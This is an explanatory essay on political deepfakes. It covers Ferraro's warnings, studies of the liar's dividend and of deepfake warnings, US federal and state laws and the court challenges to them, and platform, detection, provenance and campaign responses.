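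The evidence on what people believed is mixed. In the last survey, 44 percent of those who saw no response thought the politician had made the remark, compared with about 36 percent of those who saw either claim. Earlier surveys, which used a vaguer question, found no clear change in belief. A single claim of fakery did not lower trust in the media compared with silence, although only 23 to 33 percent of participants trusted the media to begin with. This gives little support to Ferraro's fear of growing cynicism, but the researchers did not test the effect of hearing such claims for years.

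A real campaign might produce a larger or smaller effect. The politicians in the study were out of office, their offences were remarks rather than crimes, and their replies came immediately after the scandal. In one survey, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim eliminated an already small gain.

The difference between text and video matters most for Ferraro's argument. Dismissing real evidence as fake worked better against written reports, which people could forge long before AI, than against video, where deepfakes should have made the tactic more plausible.

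### Real recordings called fake in politics

In January 2021, after the attack on the Capitol, Trump posted a video conceding the election. Several of his supporters on the social network Parler suggested that it might be manipulated, according to CyberScoop's *Deepfake laws emerge as harassment, security threats come into focus*. They were rejecting unwelcome news, much as participants in the deepfake experiments by Barari and colleagues doubted scandals about their own party. This was not a liar's dividend in the strict sense, because Trump himself did not call the video fake. The article quotes Ferraro on the attack and on new deepfake laws, but not on the video.

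In August 2024, Trump claimed that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd at a Detroit airport rally. Thousands of people had attended, and news organisations had filmed them. Trump was using the possibility of forgery to deny a rival's real popularity rather than to escape a scandal of his own. The many other recordings made his claim easy to disprove, but someone who saw only the accusation might not have looked for them.

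Politicians have made similar claims without mentioning AI. After police violence in Catalonia in 2017, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, said he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012" and urged patience. He didn't need to show that any particular picture of the violence was false.

The most serious example comes from Gabon. According to Schiff and colleagues, an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped to spur a failed military coup there. This is closer to the national security danger Ferraro described than any of the American cases. Unlike in his North Korea scenario, where people believe a forgery, the danger in Gabon came from people who suspected one. Fear of deepfakes can also affect countries at war. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a study of Sudan, uses the term "perceived AI deepfake" for cases where people reject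 correct but unfavourable information by assuming it might be fake.

In these cases, people called real recordings fake, sometimes with grave results. None of the cases shows that the tactic changed the outcome of an election.

### Whether warnings make the problem worse

If the liar's dividend grows as people learn about deepfakes, Ferraro's warnings could add to it. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow tested part of this worry in two online experiments in 2020, reported in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (2022). A general warning made people more likely to think a video was fake, even when it was real, and did not help them tell real videos from fake ones.

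In the first experiment, 1,396 people watched an actor play a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the real recording and half saw a deepfake of it. Some of the clips appeared below a warning that computers could now convincingly make people appear to say things they had never said. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale whether the video was a deepfake. The warning moved ratings towards "fake" by 0.5 points for the deepfake and 0.73 points for the real video, though the difference between the two shifts could be due to chance.

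The second experiment used a real clip from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that Romney was a Republican, so the clip was likely to surprise them. Among those who got no warning, 24 percent thought the clip was a deepfake, compared with 35 percent of those who got one. The warning also made participants less accurate about Romney's record, reducing the share who said he had ever supported access to abortion by 14 percentage points.

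This is good evidence that a careless warning can do harm, but the conditions were unusual. The warning appeared directly above the clip, and many viewers may have assumed it was there for a reason. Ternovski and colleagues did not measure how long the effect lasted, and they caution that other ways of teaching people about deepfakes might not have the same effect. Neither experiment included a politician who called the video fake. Schiff and colleagues studied such claims but did not vary what people had learned about deepfakes beforehand. So neither team tested Chesney and Citron's full prediction, that education makes a liar's claim more effective.

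Ferraro also recommends education that goes beyond a one-line warning. In his testimony, he praised a ten-week course for older people and Finland's practice of teaching media literacy to all ages. In an article carried by The Conway Daily Sun, a researcher reports that written information and interactive games both made people better at spotting political deepfakes. But a person who called every video fake would also catch every deepfake, so a good test of a course must include real videos too.

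Some of Ferraro's practical advice works better against fraud than in elections. He tells people to be suspicious of unexpected calls and to ring the bank or agency back on its official number. If the call was genuine, they lose a few minutes. But a voter who wrongly rejects a real recording of a candidate loses information that might have changed their vote, and can't resolve the doubt by ringing the candidate. Ferraro also advises looking for blurry backgrounds and lags in video, but genuine videos often have these too, and a politician caught on camera could point to them as signs of forgery. His advice to consider who is speaking and in what context is more useful to voters, because it can give them reasons to trust a real recording as well as to doubt a fake one.

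## Ferraro's remedies in law, on platforms and in campaigns

In his 2026 testimony to senators, Ferraro recommended public education, better coordination between government agencies, and technology that detects fakes or records where media came from. He left specific laws to Congress. He has described many deepfake bills and laws since 2019, often for clients who needed to know the rules, but these descriptions don't by themselves show that he supports them.

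### Federal laws on research and reporting

The first federal law on deepfakes was part of the annual defence act that President Trump signed on December 20, 2019. Ferraro and two colleagues explained it in WilmerHale's *First Federal Legislation on Deepfakes Signed Into Law*. The act made the Director of National Intelligence responsible for:

- a report to the congressional intelligence committees, within six months, on how foreign governments were using or could use deepfakes, particularly China and Russia
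- a notice to those committees each time there was credible intelligence that foreigners were aiming deepfakes at American elections or domestic politics
- a competition, with up to $5 million in prizes, for technology that detects deepfakes automatically.

In April 2026, the reporting requirement and the duty to notify were still in section 3369a of title 50 of the U.S. Code, *Report on deepfake technology, foreign weaponization of deepfakes, and related notifications*. Congress removed a requirement for annual updates in December 2022, leaving only the original report, due in June 2020. The code does not record whether the director delivered it. It is also unclear whether anyone won the detection prize.

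The duty to notify is the part of the law that best fits Ferraro's worry about foreign states, and it covers machine-written text as well as video. WilmerHale's summary describes who was responsible as a second thing to tell Congress, but the code makes it a condition. The director must notify the congressional committees only if a foreign government, one of its affiliates or a foreign individual can be identified as the source. Ferraro and Golson had argued that investigators often struggle to prove this. The notice also goes to the committees, not to voters or the targeted candidate, and the section sets no deadline for it, so the law doesn't ensure that anyone warns the public before a vote.

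A year later, Congress looked beyond deepfakes used as foreign weapons, as Ferraro explained in *Congress's deepening interest in deepfakes*, published in The Hill. The next defence act required the Department of Homeland Security to report every year for five years on deepfakes of all kinds, including those used for fraud or to harm vulnerable groups. It also required the Pentagon to study deepfakes of service members. A scammer had reportedly used deepfakes to pose as an admiral and take almost $300,000 from a California widow. A separate law, the IOGAN Act, directed two federal science agencies to support research on manipulated media and standards for dealing with it.

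None of these laws banned deepfakes. Ferraro thought the recommendations they called for could lead to federal regulation, and he was more confident after the Capitol attack. In January 2021 he told CyberScoop that this was "quickly becoming a regulated space", with state and federal laws that would affect people who make, use or spread deepfakes. CyberScoop also reported that he saw lawmakers' growing interest as progress.

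He was right about the states but, so far, wrong about Congress on elections. Congress had acted against sexual deepfakes by 2025 but not against AI-made media in campaigns, according to NOTUS's *Deepfakes Are Everywhere, and Many Campaigns Aren’t Prepared*. Ferraro told the senators in July 2026 that there was no national law on the dangers of deepfakes.

### State laws against election deepfakes

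In September 2019 Texas became the first state to ban election deepfakes. Its law covers videos made to deceive that appear to show a real person doing something they never did. Anyone who makes one and has it published within 30 days of an election, intending to harm a candidate or influence the result, faces up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine. California followed that October with a law that, instead of relying on prosecutions, let candidates sue anyone who acted with "actual malice" in distributing an unlabelled deepfake of them within 60 days of an election. In law, actual malice means knowing that something is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is true.

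Ferraro doubted that Texas would punish many people. Tracing a viral video to its maker takes time and money and may fail. "It’s a fair question how many people are going to be prosecuted," he said in Route Fifty's *States Try to Stop Political Deepfake Videos* (2019). He thought legislators were mostly declaring the behaviour wrong. Later evidence supports his doubt. Tech Policy Press' *Regulating Election Deepfakes*, a comparison of 18 state laws, called them largely symbolic and found no apparent prosecutions in the most recent elections. The Texas law also covered only video, so it would not have applied to a cloned voice on the telephone, as in New Hampshire.

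He viewed the states' experiments as a whole more favorably. In Malwarebytes' *Deepfakes laws and proposals flood US* (2020), he called them an example of the "laboratories of democracy", an old phrase for states trying out different policies. But he warned that cheap fakes would be very hard to legislate against, because a definition broad enough to cover them might also cover ordinary editing, such as cutting from a candidate's speech to the audience.

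That problem has turned out to be serious, because cheap fakes outnumbered AI fakes in counts from 2024. A law limited to AI misses most of the deception, but a law against all misleading edits restricts far more speech and is harder to defend in court.

By 2025, 26 states nonetheless had laws on AI-generated media in campaigns, according to a count by the American Association of Political Consultants that NOTUS reported. Some laws ban deceptive fakes near an election. Others, such as Washington's 2023 law, only require campaigns to disclose manipulated media, according to MultiState's *Deepfakes in Electoral Campaigns*.

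### The free-speech objection in court

News publishers opposed California's 2019 law. According to *Election Integrity and the First Amendment*, a law review note, their representative called deepfakes an old problem with an old solution, "more speech", and pointed out that journalists had debunked the slowed-down Pelosi video. Erwin Chemerinsky, dean of the law school at the University of California, Berkeley, replied that the First Amendment does not protect defamatory lies about public officials if the speaker knows they are false or recklessly disregards the truth. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that lawmakers had not shown they could tell a malicious deepfake from satire.

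Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and the humour site The Babylon Bee brought the case that has tested these arguments most fully, a challenge to a newer California law, AB 2839. The law applied to deceptive audio, images and video about candidates and elections, and let anyone who received them sue. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California struck it down in August 2025 in his *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025).

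Mendez agreed with Ferraro that political deepfakes put elections at risk, and he found that California had a compelling interest in dealing with them. But he relied on the state's findings and expert witness, so the ruling adds no new evidence about whether deepfakes change votes.

California lost because a law that restricts political speech for its content must use the least restrictive means of achieving its aim, and AB 2839 did not. Fraud law requires that someone relied on a lie and was harmed by it, but AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to do harm. It also penalised fakes that hurt a candidate's chances but not those that helped. Mendez thought the state could first have tried fact-checking, public education or existing laws such as defamation.

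Mendez also suggested narrower laws that might survive. One would cover only false statements about when, where or how to vote, another would cover only falsehoods that actually obstruct, coerce or intimidate voters, and a third would let only harmed candidates sue. The first would not cover the fake that Ferraro imagined in 2021, of Pelosi plotting to steal an election. California's 2019 law looks closer to what Mendez suggested, since it let only candidates sue and required actual malice, but he did not rule on it.

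California appealed the decision, and in March 2026 a law professor urged the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to uphold it (Weaver, 2026, *Brief of Professor Russell L. Weaver as Amicus Curiae*).

Other states have had similar trouble in court. In January 2026 a federal judge held Hawaii's law unconstitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). The law made it a crime to recklessly distribute deceptive media that risked harming a candidate or changing how people voted. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called it an overly broad response. That September, seven weeks before the midterms, another judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against one political committee and the former legislator who coordinates its advertising, as Lutey (2026) reported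 in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*. Montana's law required disclosures on deepfake campaign material, according to Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, so labelling rules can also be vulnerable to legal challenges.

Courts have left Minnesota's 2023 ban on political deepfakes in force for procedural reasons, without deciding whether it is constitutional. In February 2026, an appeals court refused to suspend the ban because the state legislator challenging it had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). Two months earlier, a judge found that the social media company X had not shown that the law could harm it, as Weld (2025) reported in *Judge Rejects X's Early Attempt To Block Minn. Deepfake Law*.

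These rulings show that broad bans are vulnerable to legal challenge, and that a state can lose even when it has good reason to fear deepfakes. They do not refute Chemerinsky, who was defending a law against knowing or reckless lies about candidates.

### Softer rules and existing law

Ferraro most clearly endorses rules that stop short of law. In his April 2020 essay, he praised new ethics guidelines in the House of Representatives against spreading deepfakes as "exactly the kind of accounting mechanism" that could discourage malicious use. He saw a wide gap between doing nothing and passing new legislation, and thought professional rules, agency guidance and even social norms could help fill it.

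House guidelines can't restrain a Russian intelligence officer or an anonymous forger, but they are better suited to the 2026 midterms, when many of the people using AI to attack candidates were American politicians with reputations to protect. *Generative Propaganda* also supports Ferraro, finding that creators held back for fear of legal and reputational damage. But he offered no evidence that the guidelines had changed anyone's behaviour, and most of the AI ads in the midterms carried no disclosure. Julie Sweet of the American Association of Political Consultants, which has its own code of ethics, told NOTUS that responsible consultants were labelling their content and "the bad and nefarious actors just aren’t."

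Ferraro also relies on laws that predate deepfakes. "If it is illegal without AI, it is illegal with AI," he told the senators. The New Hampshire robocall fits this approach, since the fine was for a false caller ID. But his own examples were about fraud, such as a 2024 federal rule against impersonating businesses and government agencies. To fight fraud, he also wanted federal and state officials to share more of what they knew with each other and with industry. Such sharing could also help election officials, but he did not propose it for them.

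### What platforms can do

In their March 2020 guide for businesses, Ferraro and colleagues wrote that manipulated media posed problems "beyond what platforms can do alone". A social media company can't take down an email, a phone call or a printed flyer. Still, they advised companies to report disinformation to the platforms, whose rules it sometimes breaks. They also noted that the new state laws did not change the platforms' federal immunity from liability for what users post.

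That makes removal largely voluntary. California tried to change this with AB 2655, which would have required platforms to take down candidate deepfakes that users reported close to an election. Mendez struck that law down too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). Almost all the big platforms have policies against deceptive AI in politics, but NOTUS reported in 2025 that most had made moderation less of a priority. X has dropped many of its earlier rules, according to the legal information site FindLaw. Candidates therefore now have less reason to count on removal than when Ferraro first recommended asking for it.

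### Detection and provenance technology

Detection software examines a finished file for signs that AI made it. Developers train it on known fakes and genuine recordings, and it estimates which group a new file belongs to. It can miss a fake from a newer system, or flag a genuine video that someone has compressed or edited.

With provenance technology, a camera or editing program attaches a record of where a file came from and what has been done to it, then digitally signs the record. The signature depends on the exact contents of the file, so it no longer matches if anyone later changes the picture without signing the change. Mounir Ibrahim, whose company sells such technology, compared it in CyberScoop to the "organic" label on a banana, since it may be easier to mark what is authentic than to catch every fake.

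Ferraro supports both tools. In 2022 he urged companies to use provenance technology in their videos, and in 2026 he told the senators that wider use of both could help people tell facts from fakes. But he said the best defence "lies between our ears".

His caution is justified. There was still no agreed standard for judging deepfake detectors when The Cipher Brief described a White House plan to turn a federal test programme into formal guidelines for courts, platforms and apps. The Brennan Center found in 2026 that voters who ask a chatbot instead may get a wrong answer.

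Provenance has other limits. Many genuine recordings have no signature, and a screenshot or re-upload can remove one, so a missing signature doesn't mean that a video is fake. A valid signature doesn't rule out a staged event either, since Promobot could have filmed its staged Tesla accident with a signing camera. The technology is most useful against the liar's dividend, because a politician will find it harder to dismiss a recording signed from the moment of capture. However, a bystander who films a scandal may not have a camera that signs recordings.

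### The Zelensky deepfake

In March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, a video appeared online in which President Zelensky seemed to tell his soldiers to surrender. In *The Zelensky deepfake is a warning for Corporate America*, Ferraro called it a "mediocre lip-sync" of Zelensky's face and voice. Nobody had established who made it, but the Ukrainian government had been warning for weeks that Russia might release manipulated video. Warning people about a likely falsehood before they see it is called prebunking.

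The fake spread quickly. Zelensky answered with a video from the streets of Kyiv, saying Ukrainians would lay down their arms only after victory. The major social media companies removed the fake the same day, and it caused little confusion. Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS called it a "best-case scenario". The public had been on guard, the forgery was poor, Zelensky was a trusted figure who could rebut it to millions of followers, and the fake clearly broke the platforms' rules.

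Ferraro concluded from this that companies should warn employees in advance and plan a response. He also advised executives to keep verified accounts and speak often enough that people know their real voice. If a fake appears, the company should answer quickly with genuine content, ask platforms to remove the fake, and recruit trusted allies to repeat the rebuttal.

One case can't show which of these steps worked, because so much went right at once. The video might have failed just because it was poorly made, or because people hardly expected Zelensky to surrender. The experiments by Barari and colleagues suggest that a bland fake is harder to spot than a sensational one. A forger who learned from Zelensky's case would make a better video with a more believable message.

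### A fake three days before a vote

Ferraro addressed this advice to companies, so the campaign example here is only an illustration. Suppose a video appears on the Saturday before a Tuesday election in which a candidate for governor seems to tell donors she will close three rural hospitals. She never said it, but it sounds like something a politician might say in private.

The early warning has to come weeks in advance. A vague warning that videos may be fake could make voters doubt real ones too, as Ternovski and colleagues found. The campaign would probably do better to tell supporters and local reporters where it posts the candidate's statements and how to check a suspicious clip. Signing its own videos would help if a forger altered one of them, but not if the forger faked a secret recording, because nobody would expect that to carry the campaign's signature.

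Her voice helps only with people who already know it. Zelensky was among the most watched people in the world, while many voters may never have heard a candidate for governor speak at length. On Saturday afternoon she could post a reply explaining where she was on the evening in question, with a full recording of the event if one exists. Speed matters because some people will vote before they hear the answer. But a prominent rebuttal also brings the accusation to people who had missed it, so a campaign might first check how far the video has spread.

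The campaign would report the video to every platform that carried it. Even if a platform removed it by Sunday, copies could keep circulating in private messages. A lawsuit, which Ferraro and colleagues listed as the last resort for companies, would be unlikely to finish before Tuesday.

Allies may therefore matter most. Ferraro suggested business leaders, former officials and celebrities as allies for a company. For the candidate, a donor who was in the room or a respected figure from the other party would be more convincing than her own staff. Such support also helps to distinguish her from a candidate who really did say the words. A guilty candidate could follow the same plan and deny everything by Saturday afternoon, but would find it harder to produce independent witnesses or a full recording.

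### How prepared campaigns are

Campaigns had received similar advice before Ferraro wrote his. In September 2019, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2019) told them to get expert briefings, rehearse the ways a fake could target their candidate, and find contacts at the platforms before an emergency. Matt Hodges, a strategist at DigiDems, which places technology workers in Democratic campaigns, gave much the same advice in 2025. He told NOTUS that if a candidate posts consistently in their own voice, "voters develop an ear for what’s real." His claim agrees with Ferraro's lesson from Zelensky, but neither man cited a test of the idea.

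Few politicians seem to have acted on any of this. More than a dozen members of Congress from both parties told NOTUS they had no emergency plan for election deepfakes. Asked whether his office had one, the Republican Tim Burchett replied, "None whatsoever. So I suspect we’ll get popped on something." Senator Amy Klobuchar, who had already been the target of a vulgar deepfake, called for a ban on deepfakes of candidates but did not answer a question about her own office's plans. The interviews were more than a year before the midterms, so some campaigns may have prepared since.
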